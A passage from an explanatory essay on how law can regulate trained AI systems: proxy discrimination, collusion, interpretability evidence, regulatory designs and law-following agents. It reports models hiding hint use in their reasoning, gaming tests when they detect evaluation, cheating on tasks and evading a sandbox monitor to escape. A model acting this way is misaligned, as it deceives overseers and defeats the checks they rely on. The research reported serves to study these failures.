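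But such a test could easily miss collusion if investigators paired a program with the wrong competitor. When Calvano and colleagues took a Q-learning program that had colluded with one competitor and paired it with a different one, it looked fairly competitive at first. Investigators would need both sellers' programs as they were at the time. For a language model, that includes its instructions and notes, since small changes to these can alter its prices.

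High prices can also arise without punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level if one seller uses a standard kind of learning algorithm and the other maximizes its own revenue. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) objects that this isn't collusion, because one of the two sellers is behaving competitively. An investigator who accepted that view could still pursue the other seller.

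*Learning to Charge More* describes an audit that examines a seller's own data instead of searching for threats. The audit tests, roughly, whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices, given what its competitors charged. A seller would fail if it earned $33.75 by staying at $1.92 when it could have earned $41 at $1.66. A seller that was merely bad at pricing would also fail, so a failed audit is better grounds for an investigation or an order to change the software than for a criminal charge.

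No US court has yet punished companies for tacit collusion that their algorithms learned independently. Prosecutors may still ask what a company knew. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that can't explain its pricing software may therefore get less credit for its compliance program, but prosecutors would still have to prove an agreement.

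### Market manipulation

Rules on market manipulation raise the same problem when they require intent, as some discrimination claims do. US law forbids spoofing on futures markets, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A trader can place large fake buy orders to push the price up, sell at the higher price, and then cancel the fake orders. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after hearing from the programmer who had built his software. A system trained on trading profits could learn to spoof without anyone asking it to, and prosecutors would then have no such witness. They might still prove intent if the firm noticed the pattern and kept the system running. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation avoids much of this difficulty because it also prohibits orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or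 price, regardless of intent.

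## Finding out what a trained model relies on

A regulator who suspects that a bank's model relies on ethnicity, or a patent owner who suspects that a network performs a claimed step, has to prove it without being able to simply read how the model works. They can experiment on the model from outside, examine the numbers inside it, read its stated reasons or use circumstantial evidence. These methods support different conclusions, and some need far more access than others.

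### Changing the input

The easiest test is to submit the same application twice with one detail changed. If the answers differ, the detail affected the decision, at least for that application. A chatbot's answers also vary at random, so the investigator has to submit both versions many times and compare the averages.

A test that changes only the protected field can't detect that a model relies on a proxy. The bank's data include three flags, each covering 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The model never receives an applicant's group, so changing A to B on the form has no effect and the model passes. Changing one flag does have an effect, but understates how much the model relies on the flags together. An applicant with all three has a 98.5% chance of belonging to A, and the model predicts a default rate of 9.9%. Removing one flag lowers the prediction by only 0.9 points, to 9.0%, because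 the other two still indicate group A. Removing all three lowers it by 4.8 points, to 5.1%.

To build a matched pair that varies the details associated with a trait, the investigator has to know what those details are and decide which to change. If one of them is a flag that also marks streets that flood, changing it changes a real risk factor too. A matched pair shows that the changed details, taken together, affect the model's output, but the investigator needs other evidence to show why.

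Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models as job screeners, using real résumés that differed only in the names at the top and telling the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, four open-weight models treated Black and white candidates almost alike. When the researchers added a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, the gap in interview rates for one of these models, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 percentage points to 11. The gaps consistently favored Black and female candidates, which US employment law forbids as much as favoring white or male candidates.

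Removing the names didn't solve the problem. When the researchers listed membership in a college's alumni network on anonymous résumés, the models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. But a college can also signal prestige or location, so these pairs alone don't prove that the models were responding to race.

Investigators may also fail to test the detail that affects a model's decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such details. In one loan task, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical.

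### Reading a trait from inside the model

An investigator with the weights can also examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a trait from those activations. In the X-ray experiment, the new layer that recovered patients' race from a frozen disease model was a probe.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the trait, but the model may not use it. Suppose the last layer of a lending model holds two numbers, $h_1$ for income and $h_2$ for living in a flagged postcode, and the score is $2h_1 + 0h_2$. A probe can detect perfectly from $h_2$ whether an applicant lives in a flagged postcode, even though $h_2$ has no effect on the score.

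A simple probe may also miss a trait that the model stores in a complicated form. A powerful probe may itself infer the trait from details such as district and surname, in which case its success reflects the data more than the model. Investigators can check for this by training the same probe on the raw applications. If it does just as well there, its success on the activations is little evidence that the model stores the trait.

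### Removing the trait and watching the result

To find out whether a model uses a trait, researchers can alter the trait's internal representation and see whether the decisions change. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over prompts about Black people and over prompts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents race. While the model read résumés, they moved every activation to a neutral point along that direction. Leaving out a rescaling step, the edit is

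$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $v$ is the activation, $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups.

For example, let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose the groups average 7 and 3 along it, so that $b = 5$. A résumé with activation $(5, 5)$ scores $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$, the typical value for the first group. The edit subtracts $2u$, which leaves $(3.8, 3.4)$. This scores 5, halfway between the two averages. The edit doesn't change anything the model represents at right angles to $u$.

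The edit, which also covered gender, reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also shrank the preference for Howard and Morehouse, although the researchers had found the race direction using invented scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, since a preference based on prestige alone would probably have survived.

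Interventions can also damage a model, in which case a change in its decisions proves little. Setting the race and gender directions to zero, instead of to the midpoint, left two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Even setting them to the midpoint lowered the smaller model's score on a standard test of knowledge by 3.7 points, though two other models lost less than half a point. Investigators should therefore also try removing an unrelated direction, to see how much disruption any edit of that size causes.

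An edit that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because a model may represent race in several places. Removing one may leave others that have the same effect, as with the bank's three flags.

### Recovering a whole algorithm

A patent owner needs more than this to prove that a network performs every claimed step. Researchers have recovered complete methods from small networks. The standard example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network that adds numbers on a circle, as on a clock. Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. The circle had 113 positions, and the network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

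Nobody told the network how to add. From its weights, the researchers worked out that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a clock, 8 hours is a turn of 240° and 7 hours is 210°. Together they make 450°, a full circle plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network's first layer converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines of the angles $wa$ and $wb$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/113$. The middle layers combine them using the identity

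$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar one for the sine. The output layer then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is correct.

One circle would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the nearest wrong answer, which scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998. The network therefore uses five values of $w$ and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores high for one value usually scores low for others.

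The researchers confirmed this account by changing parts of the network and its output. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with short formulas, and the network's accuracy didn't change. If someone held a patent on adding numbers by rotation, these results would be strong evidence of infringement, even though nobody had written the steps.

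The network memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the rotation method. It answered nearly all the pairs it hadn't trained on correctly only after about 10,000 passes. Anyone who tested it only on the training pairs would have seen correct answers for most of this time and missed the change of method.

Two networks may also do the same addition differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that changing the training settings produces different circuits (internal mechanisms), but argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies them. Both can be true, because whether two networks use the same method depends on how abstractly one describes it.

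### How far this gets on large models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network trained on one task, and they warned that larger models use more and bigger circuits. Even for this task, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still explaining three years later why training reliably arrives at such a solution. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the company's large models that "our understanding of them is poor".

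Researchers have had more success with the narrower task of looking for one named concept inside a large model. The edits to the race direction worked on models with up to 27 billion weights. By November 2026 Anthropic was using readouts from inside its models in its safety audits, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how clearly the readouts connect a concept to something the model did. For the concept "this is a test", 43% of the transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored 6 or more, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

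A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the concept to a concrete choice, which a probe can't establish. But the score still depends on a judge's interpretation, and cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without the concept, which an intervention would measure.

Searching for a named concept also requires knowing what to look for. An auditor can search for race because the law names it. A patent owner who needs to find every step of a method in a large model has a much harder task, as does anyone looking for a forbidden criterion that nobody has thought of.

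### Asking the model

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, but it can leave out information the model used. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports a 2025 test in which Anthropic added hints about the answer to exam questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

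Models' stated reasoning also leaves out factors that matter legally. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In the loan task in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses in which religion had changed the decision.

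Investigators' findings also depend on which text they get. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched for keywords and found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers that users see. A bank that kept only the final answers would have lost most of these acknowledgments. Keyword searches tend to overcount, though, because text can mention a hint without indicating that the model relied on it.

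These percentages are less reliable than they look. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which is critical of stated reasoning, cites a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, which repeated the test on thirty models, found one reason. When a hint points to the right answer, the model may have solved the question on a second try instead of using the hint. Asked again without the hint, models got about 41% of these questions right at least once. The replication also failed to reproduce the published figures for DeepSeek R1, and two judge models gave very different scores to the same transcripts. It did confirm that newer models still follow hints, often without mentioning them.

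Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them show any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take the student 6 minutes. A lending decision takes much less calculation, so a model could easily make one without any of its real reasons appearing in its text.

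If a model's reasoning mentions using something forbidden, that is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but the absence of such a mention is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on it.

### Proof from circumstances

Courts often decide without direct evidence whether someone used a trade secret. Sarah Tishler of the law firm Beck Reed Riden has collected cases that could guide lawsuits over AI. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a federal court in California let a claim proceed because the defendant's software allegedly had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.

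Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared features, because two engineers may independently choose the same good design but have little reason to make the same error. If an independent developer had a 1% chance of making each of three unrelated errors, the chance of making all three would be one in a million.

This reasoning is riskier with trained models, because two models can learn the same three errors from the same web page without either developer copying the other. A company could protect itself by planting a few distinctive errors in files it never publishes. If a competitor's model reproduced them, public data couldn't explain the match, just as a long extracted passage is hard to explain unless the model trained on the text.

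In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), the evidence of copying included how quickly a competitor of WeRide, a self-driving car company, had developed its technology. A former WeRide executive had allegedly taken the company's source code and founded the competitor, which demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar on the front center of the roof, as WeRide did and most companies didn't. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

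Tishler points out that AI companies release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is weaker evidence. Coding agents weaken the argument further, because ten weeks no longer looks impossibly short.

The best evidence is usually inside the defendant's systems, but a trade-secret plaintiff, like a patent owner, needs a plausible case before getting access to it. xAI accused OpenAI of trade-secret theft after former xAI employees allegedly took source code with them. The judge dismissed the claims because xAI had alleged no facts connecting OpenAI's own conduct to the theft, so the court never considered how to trace a stolen file's influence on a finished model.

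Outsiders can sometimes learn enough about a model to start a patent case. HLK's *Is AI Patent Infringement Detectable?* (2022), written by patent attorneys, explains that an engineer who has a program's executable file can translate it back into rough source code. By comparing this code with open-source libraries, the engineer can often recognize a neural network and work out what inputs it gets. If the company runs the model only on its own servers, outsiders can only send it queries. HLK notes that even a partial reconstruction may justify a lawsuit, and that disclosure can then provide the remaining evidence.

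A court or auditor needs more than the current weights. Matched-pair tests must be run on the version of the model that made the disputed decisions, with the same instructions and filters. Probes and interventions require the weights and permission to experiment on them. To trace a behavior's origin, investigators need the training data and earlier versions of the model. Tishler advises plaintiffs to demand early that the defendant preserve its engineering records, since it has the most reason to destroy those.

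### Why a passed test may not predict use

A test can miss rare failures by chance. If a model makes no errors in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 1,000 cases ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). A bank that used the model on a million applications could make 3,000 errors.

That calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. The job screeners that looked fair on bare résumés became biased when the researchers added a company description, which any real employer might include.

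A model may also recognize that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2, 2026). The figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

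Telling a model about a test changed its behavior in at least one case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. But it fits another observation, that Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the purpose-built traps in peralice's own benchmark and then cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring.

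Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test measured changed the results significantly, and true and false descriptions moved them in opposite directions. Telling it that it was being tested made no significant difference. An auditor therefore can't correct for the possibility that a model recognized the test by assuming that it behaves worse in real work than its score suggests.

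A better approach is to run the same task with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did, and to compare the results with records of real use. Developers can also monitor models while they work, but that is getting harder too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine a model, researchers told models to try to escape while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models had succeeded in fewer than 15% of their attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

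## Regulating behavior, implementation or the training process

Whether regulators need to understand how a trained model works depends on what the law makes them prove. In the case of the bank whose postcode flags stand in for ethnicity, a regulator can enforce an implementation rule against using ethnicity as an input just by reading the list of inputs. Enforcing a behavior rule that limits differences in refusal rates between groups requires the bank's decisions and the applicants' ethnicity, but the regulator can ignore the model. If a process rule makes the bank test its model before using it, someone has to check the bank's records. Lawmakers can also let the bank choose its method and make it liable for any harm, but then applicants have to discover and prove that the model harmed them.

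Scholars compared similar ways of regulating factories and food plants long before most lenders used machine learning. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* distinguished rules that prescribe a technology, rules that set a level of performance, and rules that make companies plan how to reach a public goal. A law could require a factory to fit a certain filter, limit what comes out of its chimney, or make it write and follow a plan for reducing pollution.

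### Banning what a system contains

Implementation rules are easy to enforce and obey. A bank can delete the data column for a forbidden criterion in an afternoon and know that it has complied. An inspector can confirm this without statistics, and before the bank has refused anyone a loan. Tesla's coded rolling stop was just as simple to remove.

These rules are also easy to avoid, even unintentionally. The bank's model still infers ethnicity from postcodes, and if those are banned, it can use surnames instead. A strict ban can even prevent the bank from training on ethnicity and then averaging it out, which would remove much of a proxy's effect.

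Implementation rules that are harder to avoid take more work to check. A broader ban on proxy discrimination, for example, would cover the postcode flag, but an inspector would need data on applicants' ethnicity to enforce it and could no longer just read a list.

Rules about results can't fully replace rules about how decisions are made, because people sometimes have a right to a decision made for proper reasons. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 20 applicants in each group have missed payments. In group B, the bank refuses those 20. In group A, it refuses only ten of the 20, but also refuses ten reliable borrowers because of their ethnicity. Both groups have a refusal rate of 20%, so a regulator who compared the rates would find nothing wrong, even though the ten reliable borrowers have a serious grievance.

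The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A written test had excluded Black candidates for promotion at a much higher rate than white candidates, but Connecticut then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The Court held that this overall result was no defense, because the law protects each individual and not just the group.

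This argument less clearly covers a proxy that nobody chose. If discrimination is wrong because it expresses contempt, a model's learned use of postcodes expresses none, and only its effects matter. But if applicants have a right to be judged on facts about themselves, marking down a reliable borrower because of their neighbors violates that right. The second view better fits US lending law, which requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal. Enforcing that view takes a lot of work, though, because finding what a trained model's decisions depend on requires experiments like those in the last section.

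### When the written version escapes

Rules for trained models can leave the opposite gap by exempting software because a person wrote it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to its preamble, this excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this definition.

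The Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a bank that trains a large network to do it will have to meet standards for its data, documentation and human oversight. Those standards won't apply if the bank's programmer instead writes a line of code refusing everyone from the northern district, even if the two systems make identical decisions. The written rule may still be illegal under discrimination law, but the bank has none of the duties that might have revealed the problem.

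The bank's two-weight model might also fall outside the definition. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind courts, exclude some uses of that method.

A company could exploit this line by training a large network, studying its decisions, and having an employee write out the most important patterns as if-then rules. A regulator could reply that such rules don't come "solely" from people, and that seems right. But the regulator would need evidence of where the rules came from, and a company that considers itself outside the Act has no reason to keep any.

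The exclusion is sensible because without it, a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts might count as AI, and because people can usually read a written program. But readable code can still do great harm. The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, was ordinary software, and its faults contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions of people who ran local branches.

Lawmakers handled the difference more carefully within the Act. Some hand-built systems that reason from encoded knowledge count as AI. If such a system is high-risk, the data standards apply only to its testing data, because it has no training data. The same approach would work for the bank's written rule. Its developer would have no training set to document but would still have to test the program.

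### Setting the result and leaving the method open

A rule about behavior closes both gaps because it applies to whatever produces the behavior. A requirement to stop at stop signs covers handwritten code, a trained network and a human driver. Scholars of regulation call such rules performance standards. They let companies find the cheapest way to comply, and lawmakers don't have to rewrite them when the technology changes.

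Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people trust performance-based regulation too readily. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns regulators not to treat it as a panacea and urges them to look closely at how they will enforce it, but doesn't argue against ever using it. Coglianese (2015) had already given a similar warning after the Volkswagen scandal, in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

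Any performance standard with a narrow test encourages the kind of cheating that Volkswagen's engineers wrote into their software. Training makes this worse, because a system can learn to meet the standard only during the test without anyone deciding to cheat.

Regulators can make the test harder to satisfy in this way by varying it, keeping parts of it secret and measuring ordinary use. Since 2017 the EU has required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, recommends that agencies using performance standards consider large penalties where fraud or evasion is likely.

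When a harm is rare, even an honest test may take too long. Ruling out a rate of $p$ harms per mile with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ miles without harm. Human drivers in the United States cause very roughly one death per 100 million miles, so to show that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker would need about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years, and by then the company would have replaced the software many times. Regulators therefore have to measure something more frequent, such as hard braking or missed stop signs, and hope that it predicts deaths.

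Some failures also appear too late. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced much of its detailed building regulation with performance requirements, such as keeping water out. Over the next decade builders put up thousands of houses that leaked and rotted. By the time owners noticed, some of the companies responsible no longer existed. A lender's model could do similar damage if its mistakes appeared only years later, when the loans fell due.

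Measuring results can be expensive too, and somebody has to choose which result to measure. Meta had to estimate users' race before it could balance who saw its housing ads. A regulator that wanted to limit memorization would have to decide how many attempts to extract a book from a model are enough, and pay for them. A regulator of lending would have to choose between comparing approval rates across groups and comparing how often borrowers with the same score repay in each group.

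The EU's newest bans show how a behavior rule can take account of training. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not supply AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans cover systems intended for this purpose. They also cover any system whose design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the company hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A regulator therefore doesn't need to find an instruction to undress people or prove that anyone wanted the model to do it. Users break the rule only if they use a system in order to generate such material, so someone who gets it by accident doesn't.

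This rule covers an unintended output only if users can get it without "significant technical modification", a limit that will probably cause disputes. Fine-tuning made chatbots reproduce memorized novels that they had refused to recite, and it might also make models produce forbidden images. If fine-tuning counts as a significant modification, a company could release a model that anyone with a little skill can turn into an illegal one. If it doesn't, developers of open-weight models may have to prevent changes that they can't see.

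### Duties on data, tests and records

Process rules are useful when regulators can't measure the result well. Coglianese and Lazer found that making companies plan and manage their own risks can work when the companies differ widely and their results are hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for AI, because the same law may have to cover a bank, a hospital and a chatbot developer, and none of them can list everything its model might do.

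The AI Act relies heavily on such rules. Developers of high-risk systems must follow data quality standards, which include examining the training data for bias, and must write technical documentation that authorities can use to assess compliance. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can demand access and explanations and order a company to keep its data and documents. Investigators also need such records to enforce the other kinds of rule.

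A bank can't check for ethnic bias if it isn't allowed to know anyone's ethnicity, so the July amendments also let more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and no other data, such as synthetic data, would do. Companies must not give other parties access to these data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect applicants' privacy, but they could make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the check, or for the bank to run it again after retraining. For most systems, using the permission is optional, so a bank can choose not to check for bias unless another rule requires it.

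Most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that companies depend on weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The Act's original bans, such as the one on manipulative AI |
| December 2, 2026 | The new bans on sexual images; older generators must also mark their output as artificial |
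| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The Act's high-risk duties don't apply to private companies' older systems unless someone significantly changes their design after the relevant date. A lender that starts using a model in November 2027 may therefore be able to keep using it for years without meeting the new standards. The duties also don't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle law.

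The main weakness of process rules is that a company can follow every step and still produce a harmful model. Perfect records wouldn't stop a network from recognizing patients' race in X-rays, and an inspector would have found nothing wrong with the number sequences in the subliminal learning experiments. Inspectors may also find it easier to check that a report exists than to judge whether it is any good. A small company may spend more on the paperwork than on fixing its model.

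### Orders to delete a model

Authorities can also make a company destroy what it built from unlawful data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has done this several times. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed using its customers' pictures.

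In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department settled a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar deletion order and a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

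If the FTC had made these companies delete only the data, the companies would have kept most of the benefit, because the weights already reflected what the models had learned. To order the models deleted, the FTC needed to know only which data had gone into which model, and a company's records can show that. It didn't have to answer the difficult technical question of which weights a particular photo had changed, or whether anyone could extract the photo from them.

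Ordering deletion is much harder to justify for a large language model. If one unlawfully copied website supplied a millionth of the training text, destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would be disproportionate. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books didn't require it to destroy its models. A deletion order also can't recall weights that others have downloaded, and it may not cover a model distilled from the original. The companies in the FTC cases agreed to these orders, so those cases don't show how far a court would go against a developer that refused.

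### Making the deployer pay

Liability requires the least knowledge from lawmakers, who don't have to choose a test or understand the model. They make the company that deploys it pay for the harm and let that company decide how much to spend on prevention. The company usually knows more than a regulator about where its system operates and what could go wrong. Liability can also treat written and trained software alike. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have argued that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

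A penalty deters a company only if the company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the law. Suppose a lender can earn an extra $1 million from an unlawful model and has a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty has to exceed $20 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. If the lender has only $5 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $250,000 and the model remains profitable.

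The chance of being caught may be very low for these harms. A rejected applicant doesn't see how the model treated everyone else, and one who suspects the model still has to prove that it caused the rejection. A tenant who pays an extra $20 a month because two pricing systems stopped competing has no reason to suspect it, and too little at stake to sue alone.

Insurance weakens the incentive further if insurers can't tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which covers a meeting of lawyers and computer scientists in Cambridge, cites cybersecurity as a warning because insurers in that field seem not to have pushed their customers into better security. Some participants were more hopeful about AI.

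Lawmakers must also decide who counts as the deployer. An employer may know little about the hiring software it rents, while the vendor that trained the software doesn't reject applicants in its own name. The vendor is best able to fix the model but has less reason to do so if only the employer is liable, and employers have less reason to choose software carefully if liability falls only on the vendor. A court could hold both responsible. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* left that option open by treating a vendor as a possible agent of its customers.

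Employers already pay for many wrongs that their employees commit at work without being told to. This supports holding a company fully responsible when its AI uses criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction, though some people think that unfair. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike an employee, can't be sued or jailed, so only the company can be penalized.

### AI agents that obey the law

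In 2025 *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposed training AI agents to follow the law. The proposal covers agents that can do most of what a person can do at a computer. They should refuse illegal orders, and also refuse to use illegal methods to carry out legal ones. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps the person they work for and they are likely to get away with it.

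Earlier proposals mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which is not feasible for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read statutes and apply them to facts. They therefore propose using training to make models follow the law, since a model that can learn a forbidden behavior without an explicit instruction might also learn to avoid such behavior.

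At present an AI agent has no laws to follow, because the law imposes duties on people and organizations. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AIs to follow the law to saying that "cows should follow the law". To solve this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving agents legal duties but not rights. Developers and users would then have to make sure that their agents fulfilled those duties. They write that although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could detect that someone was about to use it for murder.

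The proposal could help most with laws that depend on intent, which training makes much harder to apply. Fraud, for example, requires a false statement that the speaker knows is false or doesn't care whether it is true. A court could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its written reasoning and the way its developers trained it. Lawmakers could also drop the mental requirement for AI and forbid an agent to make any false statement to get someone's money.

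O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about what to require of agents that work for governments, where officials' legal immunity makes lawsuits a weak deterrent. They would have such agents pass a test of obedience to the law before any agency could use them. They are unsure what to require of private companies in advance.

An agent might pass that test and break the law afterwards. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers the legal side of the proposal workable but doubts that developers can make agents keep obeying the law, since some models have deceived people and ignored prohibitions in experiments. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that current training methods can't guarantee lasting obedience. Any disposition to obey would also be in the weights, where an inspector couldn't identify it, so a regulator would again have to judge the agent by its behavior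 in tests.

Other objections would apply even if the training worked perfectly. People resent complete enforcement even of laws they support, according to Lawfare's account of the workshop, and legislators often write rules assuming that the police will overlook small breaches. Developers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a law's exact words or its purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the agent could predict what a court would decide, as long as it doesn't count on hiding evidence or bribing the judge. They don't insist on perfect obedience to every law, and consider obeying the constitution and laws against murder far more important than obeying laws against jaywalking.

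A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal, argued that an AI that did what people want would obey good laws anyway. This is only partly convincing, because the person giving the orders may want something that harms everyone else.

Law-following agents are meant as a safeguard, but they could also break discrimination law by accident. Lawfare gives the example of an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crime than women, so it uses sex as a proxy for risk and refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

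Requiring agents to obey the law also doesn't fix gaps in the law. Two pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement generally don't violate US antitrust law, so agents that obey the law perfectly could still do this.

### Five cases under each design

Unlike the rules in the other cases, patent law deliberately lets competitors reach the same result by a different method, so a rule on behavior would forbid competition that patent law allows. Learned prices raise the opposite problem, because the result costs customers money but is unlawful only if companies agreed on it. Making companies liable for these prices would achieve little unless lawmakers first made such pricing unlawful even without an agreement.

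| Case | Implementation rule | Behavior rule | Process rule | Liability for the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode as a proxy for ethnicity | A ban on the ethnicity column misses it; a ban on postcodes leaves other proxies | A limit on disparities catches it, but also catches differences in real risk | Tests can find it if the bank has data on ethnicity | Works only if applicants learn how the model treats others |
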